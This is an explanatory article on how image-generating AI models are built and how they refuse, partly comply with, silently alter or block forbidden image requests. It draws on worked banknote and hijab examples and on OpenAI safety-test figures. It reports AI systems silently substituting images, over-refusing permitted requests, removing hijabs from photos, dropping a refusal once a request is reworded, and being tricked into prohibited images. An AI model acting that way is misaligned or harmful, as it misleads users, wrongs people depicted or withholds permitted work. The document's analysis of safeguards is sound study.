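# Refusal and partial compliance when a model answers with an image

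## How does a model produce an image, and where can it decline?

Many AI assistants now answer with pictures as well as words, and people sometimes ask for pictures that break the rules of the company that runs the assistant. A text model can refuse such a request, or answer the harmless part and explain why it stops there. A model that makes images can also produce a permitted version of the picture, or offer a different picture that serves the same purpose. It can also mislead in its own way, because a finished picture doesn't show what the model left out. The responses available to a system depend on how it makes images.

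Suppose a user asks for a four-step guide to painting kitchen cabinets, with a picture for each step and the last picture in the style of a living painter. The system's policy permits all of this except imitating living artists. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports such a rule for the image generator the company launched in March 2025. Only the style of the fourth picture breaks the policy, and no answer to the request would do anyone serious harm, so it is a convenient example for following how a model produces an image and where it can decline.

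### Pictures as tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, each token being a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. It can produce images the same way if they are also represented as tokens. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) explains that an image tokenizer converts raw pixels into discrete symbols that a model can handle alongside text. An encoder network reduces the image to a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small square of the image. Usually, the tokenizer then compares each vector with the entries in a codebook, a fixed list of visual patterns, and keeps only the number of the closest entry.

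*Emu3.5* (2025), for example, describes an open model from the Chinese institute BAAI with a codebook of 131,072 entries and a text vocabulary of 151,854. Each image token covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. The model can attend to 32,768 tokens at once. Four such pictures for the cabinet guide would use half of that, not counting any text.

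The Emu3.5 tokenizer learns the codes in its codebook largely to rebuild pixels, and a single code is probably closer to a scrap of edge or texture than to a word like "cabinet". Some newer models have no explicit list of codes. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (Peng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents UniAR, which encodes visual features as strings of 64 binary digits. This allows 2^64 different codes, with no list from which anyone could remove one.

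Once text and pictures both consist of tokens, a single answer can contain stretches of each: a mixed sequence. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, write its probability as

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where x is the whole sequence, T its length, each x_t either a text token or an image token, and θ the model's weights, the same for both kinds. In words, the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. To generate, the model samples a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats; the name for this is autoregressive generation. To train, developers adjust θ so that real sequences become more probable. The *Emu3.5* team counts image tokens at half weight in that calculation, to keep them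 from overwhelming the text.

For the cabinets, the sequence would be the request, the words of step one, a marker that opens an image, the image tokens, a marker that closes it, the words of step two, and so on. In training, Peng and colleagues also put the height and width of the token grid before the opening marker, so that UniAR has the image's shape before the first image token. The formula has no separate term for declining. A sentence of refusal and a marker that opens an image are two possible continuations of the same request, and training determines how probable each is.

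After the model generates image tokens, a decoder network turns this grid of codes into pixels. Emu3.5 comes with a plain decoder and an optional diffusion decoder, which produces an image by removing noise from the whole picture over many steps. The optional decoder doubles the resolution and improves faces and lettering. The information a decoder receives matters for safety checks. UniAR's decoder receives only the visual tokens, and Peng and colleagues leave all meaning and layout to the autoregressive model. Other decoders also receive the user's text, so they could add some of the content after the last token is in place, where a program that inspects tokens would miss it.

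### Four designs

The simplest arrangement joins a chat model to a separate image model. ChatGPT used to work this way, sending written prompts to the diffusion model DALL·E 3 through a tool call. In *DuoGen*, a current research example, Shi, Zeng and colleagues connect a language model of seven billion parameters to a diffusion model that had been trained on video. When the language model predicts a begin-of-vision token, the image model receives the language model's internal activations for everything up to that point, together with all earlier images in the conversation. The two models still have separate weights. The team trained the language model alone first, then froze it while training the image model. *Argus-Unified* (2026) classes such combinations as loosely coupled. Training the language model to refuse does not change the image model.

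Emu3.5 belongs to a different type, in which one network predicts both words and image tokens and produces the image row by row from top to bottom. Halfway through, only the upper half of the image exists. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *NextFlow* that models of this type take more than ten minutes to produce one 1,024-pixel image. To speed this up, the Emu3.5 team added a further round of training, after which the model predicts an image's tokens in parallel, about twenty times faster. In that mode it no longer produces the image row by row, although it still produces text token by token.

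NextFlow, from ByteDance, generates an image from coarse to fine. For a square image, it predicts a single token, then increasingly fine grids, reaching 64 by 64 at the eighteenth step. The whole process takes about five seconds. By the eighth step, it has a rough 8-by-8 version of the entire image. Zhang and colleagues found that these early grids largely determine the layout, and that they needed extra weight in training because the later grids contain so many more tokens.

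In the remaining design a shared model writes text by predicting tokens and draws by diffusion or its close relative, flow matching. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes a recent one. It has no codebook. In training, the developers mix a clean image x with random noise ε,

$$z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\sigma\,\varepsilon$$

where σ sets the strength of the noise and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image), and the network learns to predict x from the mixture. To draw, it starts from noise and moves towards its own prediction in steps, so that a guess at the finished picture exists all along the way. Text and image pieces stand in one sequence, and every new image piece can draw on all the text before it.

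*Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) covers another design besides these four, in which the model starts with a sequence made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. The word "unified" also has more than one meaning. SenseNova-U1 processes text and images with separate weights and combines them only in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. For their experiments, Zeng and colleagues require the same weights to generate both text and images. This difference is relevant to whether what a model learns from text will carry over to the images it generates.

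### What is public about the commercial systems

The companies behind the best-known image generators have published only outlines of how their systems work. OpenAI stated in the 2025 addendum that its new generator, unlike DALL·E, was autoregressive and "natively embedded within ChatGPT". Zeng and colleagues also list Google's Gemini among the systems that now generate images within a shared language-model architecture. *ChatUMM* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao as coordinating several single-task experts. OpenAI's description deserves more weight because the company built the system, and because the work that *ChatUMM* cites for GPT-4o dates from 2024, before the native generator came out. The two accounts may also be closer than they seem, since OpenAI describes the chat model as calling an image generation tool, and a generator could share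 the chat model's weights and still be used through such a call.

The later documents reveal less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, names two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, but does not describe their architectures. (A card for a successor, ChatGPT Images 2.6, already appears on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.) Readers of the 2.5 card cannot tell whether the models use a codebook, in what order they form the picture, or whether a diffusion decoder finishes it. Researchers who want to examine or alter a generator's internals therefore work on open models such as Emu3.5 and UniAR, and it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the products most people use.

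### One request from start to finish

The cabinet request reaches the chat model first. In a model that generates mixed sequences, the next token determines whether it writes or draws. Dai and colleagues make the switch explicit in their model. An image-opening marker directly after the end of a stretch of text starts a picture, and a text-opening marker after the end of a picture starts the writing again. DuoGen learns when to draw because training scores the begin-of-vision token like any word. If the model instead writes that it cannot imitate a living painter, and makes no image, the model itself has refused in words.

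Many open models don't choose whether to answer with text or an image. Shi and colleagues observe that most unified models still require the user to specify which to produce. If the surrounding software inserts the image marker, the next token is already part of an image, so the model has no point at which to begin a written refusal.

A separate program can check the prompt before the model starts drawing, as OpenAI's safety layers do. If that program stops the cabinet guide, the result is a block. The user may see much the same apology for a block as for a refusal, but mistakes are corrected differently. Changing a refusal may require retraining the model, because the refusal comes from its weights. An operator can adjust a separate checker in an afternoon, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

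Some systems plan in words before they draw. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an intermediate version of NextFlow to write out its reasoning before generating the image tokens. Asked for "China's national treasure", models that drew directly could produce a red panda, while the model that reasoned first drew a giant panda. With the reasoning step, the score on WISE, a benchmark of world knowledge in image generation, rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The step was meant to improve accuracy, but because every image token depends on the text before it, a plan can also alter what the user asked for.

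In the cabinet example, the plan might keep the four steps but drop the painter's style. If the system delivers the guide with its last picture in a plain style and mentions the change, that is partial compliance, because the user gets the permitted part and the rest is missing or different. The system might instead guess that the user likes visible brushwork and offer a last picture in the style of the Impressionists, who are all long dead. That is redirection, a different and permitted picture that serves the user's purpose. The distinction is not sharp, and one answer can do both. If the system delivers the plain picture without mentioning the painter, that is silent substitution. The user may then think the picture is a bad imitation and ask again, or think it is a good one and believe something false about the painter.

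While a model is generating an image, an outside program can inspect the unfinished version and stop it, or someone can alter the model's internal activations to keep forbidden content from appearing. What the program can inspect at each stage depends on the model's design. In Emu3.5, a painter's style may show in the first rows, but an object in the bottom corner appears only near the end. UniAR, unusually, can interpret its own image tokens directly because it uses one tokenizer for both interpreting and generating images. A model with separate tokenizers must first re-encode the image.

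Once the image is finished, a checker that examines its pixels can withhold it. This is also a block, but it happens after the system has done all the work of generating the image. In a sequence that mixes text and images, each picture is checked separately, so steps one to three of a guide may already be on the user's screen when the fourth fails. The operator must decide in advance whether the system then leaves a gap, tries again with another plan or withdraws the whole guide.

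The text after the picture is the last place to tell the user about a change. In *DuoGen*, the new image joins the sequence and the language model continues from there, so the text that follows can describe what the picture really shows. The model does not automatically compare the picture with the request, however. In one published sample from *ChatUMM*, the user asks for a boy with fair skin and a description of the result; the description gives him olive skin and does not mention the discrepancy. Blocking a picture can add another problem, because the picture may remain in the model's context after a checker withholds it from the user. Unless the software records the removal there, the model may go on to discuss an image the user cannot see. Pictures that pass the checks can also affect later requests. If an imitation of the painter gets through, the user can next ask for all four steps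 "like the last one", and a prompt check that reads only text will find no painter's name.

Testers use two measures in particular, over-refusal and recall. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a request that policy allows. Refusing the same guide in the style of Vermeer, who died in 1675, would be a clear case. Refusing the whole original guide because of its last picture is harder to classify. It counts as over-refusal if the tester scores the four pictures separately, but as a correct refusal if the tester treats the request as one item. Recall is the share of violating images that a checker catches. If 100 finished pictures imitate a living painter and the checker stops 90 of them, its recall is 90 percent, regardless of how many allowed pictures it also stops. An operator can usually raise recall by having the checker stop doubtful cases too, but this increases over-refusal.

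## What does a good refusal of an image request look like?

Over-refusal and recall measure how often a system stops the right requests, but not what the user receives when it stops one. Two systems with the same scores can respond quite differently. One may return a grey rectangle, while another returns most of the pictures, a sentence about the missing one and something to use in its place.

Five criteria account for most of the difference between a good refusal and a bad one. The model should decline only the part of the request that breaks policy. It should tell the user what it left out or changed. It should give a reason in about a sentence, without lecturing or implying that the user meant harm. It should offer an alternative if one would serve the user's purpose. The text should match the images, so it shouldn't include a caption for a missing image or mention "the picture above"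 when there isn't one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers partial refusal in a passage about tasks beyond the model's abilities. A model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the remaining ones, refusing altogether only if it has no way to proceed. The same passage has the model simply ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher rule, which on its own would permit silence. But in both cases, the user needs to know that something they asked for is missing.

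### What changes when the answer is a picture

Unlike a warning in a written answer, a warning that accompanies a picture is separated from the content as soon as someone saves the picture. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) relays a recent case from the Guardian. Julien Odoul, a member of the French parliament for the far-right National Rally, shared a doctored picture of a real Muslim woman on X, with her hijab and long sleeves removed and the caption "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE". The Guardian could not establish which software produced the image, or whether Odoul altered it himself. If an AI tool made the edit and attached a warning, nobody who read his post saw it.

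Such images can reach a large audience. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank, analysed 1,326 posts of AI-generated imagery in India and found that sexualised depictions of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions. A caution in the surrounding text therefore cannot make an unacceptable picture acceptable. If a picture is harmless only with a label, the label has to be part of the image itself, and even then people can crop it out.

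A single detail can also decide whether the whole picture is acceptable. An ordinary nude becomes an attack on a real person once it has her face. An editor can delete an offending sentence and leave the rest of a text alone, but the parts of a picture depend on each other, so removing a detail often means remaking the picture. Even that may not be enough, because friends can still recognise a person by a tattoo or the room behind her when her face is blurred.

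A black or blurred image is a worse refusal than even a curt sentence, because it leaves the user to guess whether the request broke a rule, the checker made a mistake or the connection failed. Without knowing which, the user can't tell whether to rephrase, complain or try again. Blurring also hints that the picture is indecent, which is unfair to a real person in it if the checker was wrong.

### A six-step guide with one forbidden picture

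A shopkeeper asks for a six-step guide to teach new cashiers to spot forged banknotes, with a picture for each step: feel the paper, run a fingernail over the raised print, hold the note to the light to find the watermark, compare it with a genuine note, tilt it to watch the hologram, and call a supervisor if still in doubt. For step four, she wants a flat, sharp, life-size image of the front of a fifty-euro note for cashiers to lay beside a suspect one. She wants the image to help catch forgeries, but a forger could also use it. Suppose the policy forbids life-size, printable copies of currency but permits everything else she asked for.

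The model could refuse the whole guide. This is easy to do consistently, and it prevents captions from contradicting pictures. But it also withholds five pictures that the policy allows, and it treats a question about catching forgeries as one about making them. Refusing everything makes sense when the permitted parts add up to the forbidden one, as they might in assembly instructions for a weapon, but a drawing of a fingernail on raised print doesn't help anyone print a counterfeit note.

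Omitting the picture is better, provided that the model mentions the omission and repairs the text. Otherwise, step four still tells the cashiers to compare the suspect note with a missing picture, and step five may mention "the silver patch shown above". A careful model would rewrite step four so that the cashier compares the note with a fifty from the till that the shop already knows is good, which is arguably a better instruction than the original. If the model doesn't mention the omission, the shopkeeper will probably think it's a glitch and ask again.

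A labelled diagram helps more because it can show where the watermark, security thread and hologram should be on an outline of the note that is clearly not to scale. A new cashier needs that more than a photograph. The diagram is a safer substitute because the original picture is dangerous for how closely it resembles a real note. Changing the medium doesn't help when the information itself is dangerous. A diagram of how the parts of a weapon fit together is at least as useful to the wrong person as a photograph, and a written description may be clearer than either. So the model has to work out whether the harm comes from the resemblance or the information before it decides what to offer instead. The diagram must also be accurate, and image models do misplace details, so it would be sensible to point the shopkeeper to the central bank's own specimen images as well.

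Last, the model could draw an altered note without saying so. It gets the colour roughly right but moves the security thread and puts the hologram on the wrong side, so that no one could pass off a printed copy. The guide looks complete, so the shopkeeper has no reason to check it. A cashier then compares a genuine fifty with the picture, sees that they differ and turns the customer away. Refusing the whole guide would have left the cashiers untrained, but with this one they learn the wrong security features.

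The best answer here is five pictures as ordered, the diagram as the fourth, and one sentence beside the diagram: "This is a labelled diagram because I can't make life-size copies of banknotes; for comparison, use a note you know is genuine." The sentence states the change and the reason, and it doesn't mention crime. It should be beside the diagram because people skip a general notice at the end and may print the pages separately. For the same reason, the words "diagram, not to scale" should be inside the image. In a mixed sequence of text and image tokens, the model can write the sentence first and then draw the image to match. A block that comes after the text is harder to reconcile with it, and what should follow an interrupted image depends partly on how the generator works.

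### Requests with no acceptable part

Some requests leave no room for partial compliance, and sexual images of children are the clearest case. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, sexual content involving minors was the only content OpenAI classed as prohibited in the February 2025 edition of the Spec. A model could not even transform such material when the user supplied it, though it could transform restricted content, such as hazardous information or sensitive personal data. The October 2025 edition lists the creation of child sexual abuse material among the things OpenAI's models should never facilitate, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these red lines unchanged a year later.

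A sexual image of a child does harm without any further step, unlike the forged banknote, which does harm only if someone spends it. A cropped, blurred or more fully clothed version keeps the sexual purpose, and someone can use another tool to turn it into the image originally requested. Offering "something milder" would also start a negotiation over how much is too much. A good refusal here is therefore short and plain, and doesn't describe what would have been allowed. It can still direct the person to help, because that isn't a version of the picture. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, along with a new detection tool.

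If one picture in a six-step guide is of this kind, the model should normally refuse the other five too, because the request is evidence of what the guide is for. But the category needs clear limits. It excludes a nurse's anatomical diagram and a lesson on body safety for seven-year-olds, and a model that refuses everything related to the subject will fail to help the people who protect children.

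### What developers have published

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the rules for the company's March 2025 image generator in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing particular real-world harms. She argued that people in AI laboratories easily imagine how others might abuse a new capability but undervalue what is lost when they forbid it, such as a joke between friends or a use that nobody at the company had thought of. She also held that laboratory employees should not be the ones to decide what people may create.

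Her best example concerns edits that the model used to refuse because they seemed offensive, such as "make this person heavier" or a request to make someone's eyes look more Asian. The refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian was shameful. A refusal can insult people even without lecturing them, and a softer tone would not have helped here, so the remedy was to allow the edits.

Jang took a similar approach to hate symbols. A complete ban on swastikas would remove educational and cultural uses, so OpenAI was working on technical methods to identify harmful uses. She chose caution for minors, with stronger protections across research and product. She rejected any test of which public figures are important enough to protect, and OpenAI instead created a list that let people opt out of being depicted. The list is the weakest part of the scheme because people have to know about the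 danger before it reaches them, and a private person whose photograph a stranger uploads is unlikely to have signed up. One reader asked beneath the essay about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

Jang wrote about which pictures to permit, while the Model Spec covers how a model should behave when it declines. OpenAI introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This edition rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. What the model does includes replacing the fourth picture of a guide. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August had already added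 a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

According to Mowshowitz's account of the October edition, a model should also seek clarification where it needs to, or offer safer alternatives. It should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work, which matters when a chat model sends its prompts to a separate image generator. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The complaint is fair for images, because offering a safer alternative is sound advice, but its usefulness depends almost entirely on which alternative the model chooses.

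Users are also partly responsible. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, says that people who break the rules or bypass the safeguards may lose access.

Anthropic's Claude models do not generate images, but the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers partial compliance. Claude may help with part of a task and does not always have to give reasons for declining. It must be open about the fact that it is declining, however, and the constitution considers it a form of dishonesty to pass off a watered-down result as the full one. In the shopkeeper's case, a model following this rule could draw a diagram without explaining why, but could not present the invented note as a real one.

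### Changing the picture without telling the user

The first argument for silence is that every prompt leaves most of the picture open. "A cashier at a till" specifies neither her age nor her hair, and a model that announced each of its choices would attach a long list of notes to every picture. Silence also gives people who break a rule by accident a usable image, with no hint that anyone suspected them. And someone probing the system can learn from a notice which word to change next.

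That last argument is strongest when the user is a deliberate attacker. OpenAI reports in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 that it trained the thinking mode, which reasons before it draws, to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. It does this through safe completions, answers that are as useful as policy allows. How well this training works is a separate question from whether the model should tell the user about the change. Few people would insist that an attacker deserves an explanation, but a model can mistake the shopkeeper for an attacker.

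Keeping a change secret is also less useful with pictures than with text, because an attacker knows exactly what he asked for and can see at a glance that it isn't there. The person who fails to notice is usually the one who trusted the picture. A notice also doesn't have to reveal what triggered the rule. An attacker learns almost nothing from "I changed the fourth picture" that he couldn't already see in the picture. Silent changes also make the developer's statistics less accurate, since a tester who counts refusals would score the invented banknote as a success.

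Image tools already make many unannounced changes that no safety policy requires. *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that DALL·E 3, ChatGPT's former image model, produced romanticised pasture scenes 94 percent of the time. ChatGPT rewrote prompts before passing them to the model. A user who asked for a pig farm could open the image and read the rewritten prompt, but nothing in the picture showed that the user hadn't asked for grass.

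The effect is more personal with photographs. Tech Times UK, in *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), reported that Rhiannon Morgan found an AI edit of a workplace photograph had smoothed away the signs of her rare skin condition. BBC Wales then tested several tools and found that they also removed visible differences from people's pictures. In a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two removed the hijab and invented hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes with a distorted or partial covering. This is the researcher's own summary, but a failure in nearly every service is unlikely to be due to chance.

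Google's experience in early 2024 shows how a reasonable default can go wrong. When users asked its Gemini assistant for German soldiers of 1943, it produced people of several ethnicities in Nazi-era uniforms, and Google suspended its generation of images of people. In a blog post on 23 February 2024, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for someone walking a dog may not all want to see the same kind of person. He said the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts outright. Raghavan acknowledged that users who ask for a particular kind of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. This is Google's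 own account of its mistake, but it fits the images that users had published.

The dog walker and soldier examples suggest that a model may silently fill in details the request left open, but should mention any change to details the request settled. A date or a uniform settles many details by implication, and an uploaded photograph settles the face and clothes unless the user asks to change them. The current Model Spec is consistent with this. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should work what it knows about the user into its answer silently or naturally where it can, but should not override the details of the request. He also quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

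Some products can tell users once that they change images, instead of every time. A drawing app for young children might routinely replace gore with something tame and tell parents so when they install it. The person responsible for the child then knows what the app does, even though the child sees no notice.

### The hijab and the dress

Requests that would harm a person in the picture are much harder than the banknote request. *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts a test of one such request on four assistants by Johana Bhuiyan of the Guardian, with results published on 1 October 2026. She gave each assistant an AI-generated image of a woman in a hijab and asked it to remove the hijab. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did so. Google's Gemini declined, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without consent, but when then asked to make the woman look more "western",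 it produced her without the hijab. Claude replied that it had no image-editing feature and would not remove someone's hijab in any case.

ChatGPT and Grok both declined to remove a woman's dress. Young reports that ChatGPT explained the refusal by saying that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, while taking off a dress would expose the body. It later accepted that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". Grok called the hijab edit "relatively straightforward". For the dress, it offered a "less explicit version" with underwear, other clothes or a "partial reveal".

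The Guardian also tested the chatbots with images of a Sikh man in a turban and a Catholic nun in a habit. ChatGPT removed both garments. Gemini removed the habit, but removed the turban only when asked to make the image look more western.

SmarterArticles concludes that the systems draw the line at skin. That is about right for ChatGPT, whose refusal protected the woman's body from exposure but gave no weight to her reasons for covering her hair. It is too generous to Grok, which refused explicit nudity but offered underwear or a "partial reveal", both of which show skin. Grok's offer has the form of a usable alternative, since it declines the worst part of the request and proposes something close. Another outfit might be harmless, but if the woman were real, showing her in underwear or partly undressed would do her a milder version of the same harm.

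Gemini gave the most principled reason for refusing, which was consent, but did not apply it consistently. If consent was missing when the user asked for the hijab to come off, it was still missing when he asked for a western look. Gemini's refusal therefore protected the woman only from one wording of the request. The second request did not mention the hijab, so Gemini removed it on its own assumption that a western woman would not wear one. A stated reason is useful only if the model also applies it to the next request. Claude's answer protected the woman's religious identity as well as her body, but Claude cannot edit pictures, so it gave up nothing by declining.

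This was a small test involving a woman who did not exist, and a chatbot's answer can differ from one attempt to the next. The chatbots' explanations are also weak evidence of what caused their behaviour, because a model asked to justify a decision will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the decision. ChatGPT's late concession shows that it could state the religious objection, but not that the objection would influence its next edit.

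The harm is real. *xA deepfakes* (GRB, 2026) noted in November that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the publication Muslim Girl, is suing xAI over sexual deepfakes that removed her hijab. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the Guardian that unveiling Muslim women may not clearly break platform rules "but it's still harmful".

A flat ban on the edit would also block legitimate requests. A woman may want to see her own photograph with a new hairstyle, and a costume designer may need the same character with and without a headscarf. Jang's objection to prudish refusals applies to both cases. The current Model Spec's advice on clarification would support asking whether the person in the picture has agreed, but anyone can lie about that. A more robust answer would leave the photograph alone and offer a picture of an invented woman with the hairstyle or costume. This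 would still help the designer, and it would keep a man who wants to humiliate a particular person from getting an edited image of them. It would help the woman with her own photograph less, because she could see the hairstyle only on someone else.

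## How do deployed systems refuse and block images, and how well?

The Guardian's test was too small to show how often a system lets a forbidden picture through, which takes hundreds or thousands of prompts to measure. OpenAI runs tests of this size on its image models and publishes some of the results, along with an outline of its checks. Google and xAI have published less, mostly in developer documentation and public statements.

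### OpenAI's checks, in order

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to show him in handcuffs at the office. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists fabricated or compromising depictions of real people among the content the company guards against. The system can stop this request at three points.

Before the image model receives anything, a language model first checks the request against policy. OpenAI calls a stop at this stage an "upstream refusal", but its description doesn't say whether the chat model itself declines or a separate model overrules it. In either case, stopping here wastes the least time because the user hasn't waited for a picture. The reply can also be specific. For example, ChatGPT can explain that it won't show a real person under arrest and offer to draw an invented office worker.

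If the request passes, the chat model calls the image tool, and a second check covers all the text and images that go into the tool. For this check, OpenAI uses a "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model that it trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt and about OpenAI's content policies. The model considers text and images together, which matters for edits because a photo and an instruction that are each acceptable can produce a harmful image when combined. For example, the instruction "add handcuffs and two police officers" could be for a film poster, but applied to a portrait of a real man at his desk, it would produce a fake arrest.

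The same safety model then checks the finished image before the user sees it. This can catch problems that were not evident in the prompt, because the generator fills in whatever the prompt left open.

In its test results, OpenAI defines a block only as an outcome with no image shown. In ChatGPT, the chat model can explain the missing image if the image tool reports what happened. Developers who call the image model directly through OpenAI's API may get much less explanation. A complaint on the company's community forum, *API Issue*, reproduces one such response, an HTTP 400 (bad request) error with a message that the safety system had rejected the request and an address to contact in case of a mistake. The developer had asked for six images and received none. In other cases, according to the post, the API returns fewer images than requested and gives no reason for the missing ones. An app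 that relies on that response can't tell its users which image broke which rule.

The developer complained mainly of over-refusal, saying that the API rejected requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT, even with moderation set to "low". This is one person's experience, and stricter checks in the API are only one possible cause. ChatGPT's chat model writes the prompt that the image tool receives and may soften the user's wording, while the API may pass a developer's wording to the image model unchanged.

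Because the checks run one after another, the recall of the whole chain is more informative than the recall of each check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) defines recall separately for the prompt checks, the image checks and the two combined. If the prompt checks would catch 70 of 100 violating requests and the image checks would catch 80, together they would catch between 80 and 100. The total would be 94 if their mistakes were unrelated, since both would miss 6 percent (0.3 × 0.2). But their mistakes are probably related, because a case that the policy doesn't clearly cover is likely to confuse the safety model both before and after the image is generated.

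### The price of refusals in March 2025

The clearest published measurement of how much over-refusal an extra layer of checks adds is now old. OpenAI (2025) scored GPT-4o's image generator at launch, both with only the checks around the image tool and with those checks plus refusals by the chat model, which could decline in words before calling the tool.

OpenAI used two scores. "Not unsafe" is the share of cases in which the system did not produce a violating image, and "not over-refused" is the share in which it did not refuse a permitted request. With the chat model's refusals, "not unsafe" rose from 0.955 to 0.971, while "not over-refused" fell from 0.941 to 0.856.

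The refusals cut unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5 to 2.9 percent, but multiplied over-refusals by almost two and a half, from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. If the test rates held for 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted requests, the refusals would prevent 16 violating images and turn down 85 more permitted requests.

Real users don't send forbidden and permitted requests in equal numbers. If q is the share of requests that policy forbids, the number of permitted requests turned away for each violating image prevented is

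$$\frac{(1-q)\times 0.085}{q\times 0.016}$$

This is about 5 when q is one half and about 526 when q is 1 percent. The second figure is surely too high for a real product, because testers tend to choose permitted prompts that closely resemble prohibited ones, and few people ask for those. A request for a birthday card with a cat on it is unlikely to be refused. Still, a designer can't simply add the two scores and pick the configuration with the higher total, because the balance between them depends on q. The number of wrongful refusals worth accepting to stop one prohibited image also depends on the category. Refusing eighty-five birthday cards would be acceptable if it stopped one sexual image of a child, but not if it stopped only one tasteless cartoon.

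The chat model probably over-refuses because it must decide from the prompt, before the picture exists. A request for "a wounded soldier for a history lesson" could produce a sober illustration or gore. A checker that examines the finished picture doesn't have this problem. In the week of the launch, Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* announced a move away from blanket refusals, yet it was the chat model, the layer that refuses in words, that turned away so many permitted requests.

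### ChatGPT Images 2.5

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting its results differently. For the 2.5 card, it wrote prompts to elicit violating images in every category it tracks, then ran them through the whole system with each of its two new image models, Sunburst and Flare. Each run ended in a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image that reached the user.

| Prompts and model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Blocks as a share of blocks and unsafe images |
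|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| All, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93% |
| All, Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93% |
| Sexual, Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Political, Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing, Sunburst | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, not reported by OpenAI, and is a rough estimate of recall. It probably overstates how well the checks work, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced a safe image.

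The system blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts, but drew something acceptable for nine in ten political ones. One likely reason is that the model can usually answer a political request with a similar image that is allowed. For example, instead of a faked photograph of a minister taking a bribe, it can draw an obvious caricature or show the same minister giving a speech. A sexual request usually leaves little to draw once the sexual content is removed, because that content is the whole point. OpenAI may also have stricter rules for sexual content. Its percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

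Blocking is weakest for wrongdoing, both violent and nonviolent. Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 2.86 percent of these prompts, more than five times the rate for sexual prompts, and failed to block roughly one in five of the images it should have stopped. Nudity is visible at a glance, but a checker has to interpret a picture to recognize that it shows how to commit a crime.

The differences between models deserve less attention than the differences between categories. OpenAI reports percentages instead of counts, but its figures are consistent with a set of 193 sexual prompts, of which one produced an unsafe image with Sunburst and four did with Images 2.0. For extremism, Sunburst's perfect score is consistent with a set of 39 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 7 percent would still pass all 39 about once in seventeen tries. OpenAI compared the models with a McNemar test, which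 uses only the prompts on which two systems gave different results. The overall rise in safe images since Images 2.0 was statistically significant. No change in the share of unsafe images shown was statistically significant, although Sunburst's overall share is a third lower.

OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors, and that the results hold for a fixed set of prompts. Attackers can use other prompts. In 2026, outside testers still obtained prohibited images from ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), and from newer OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

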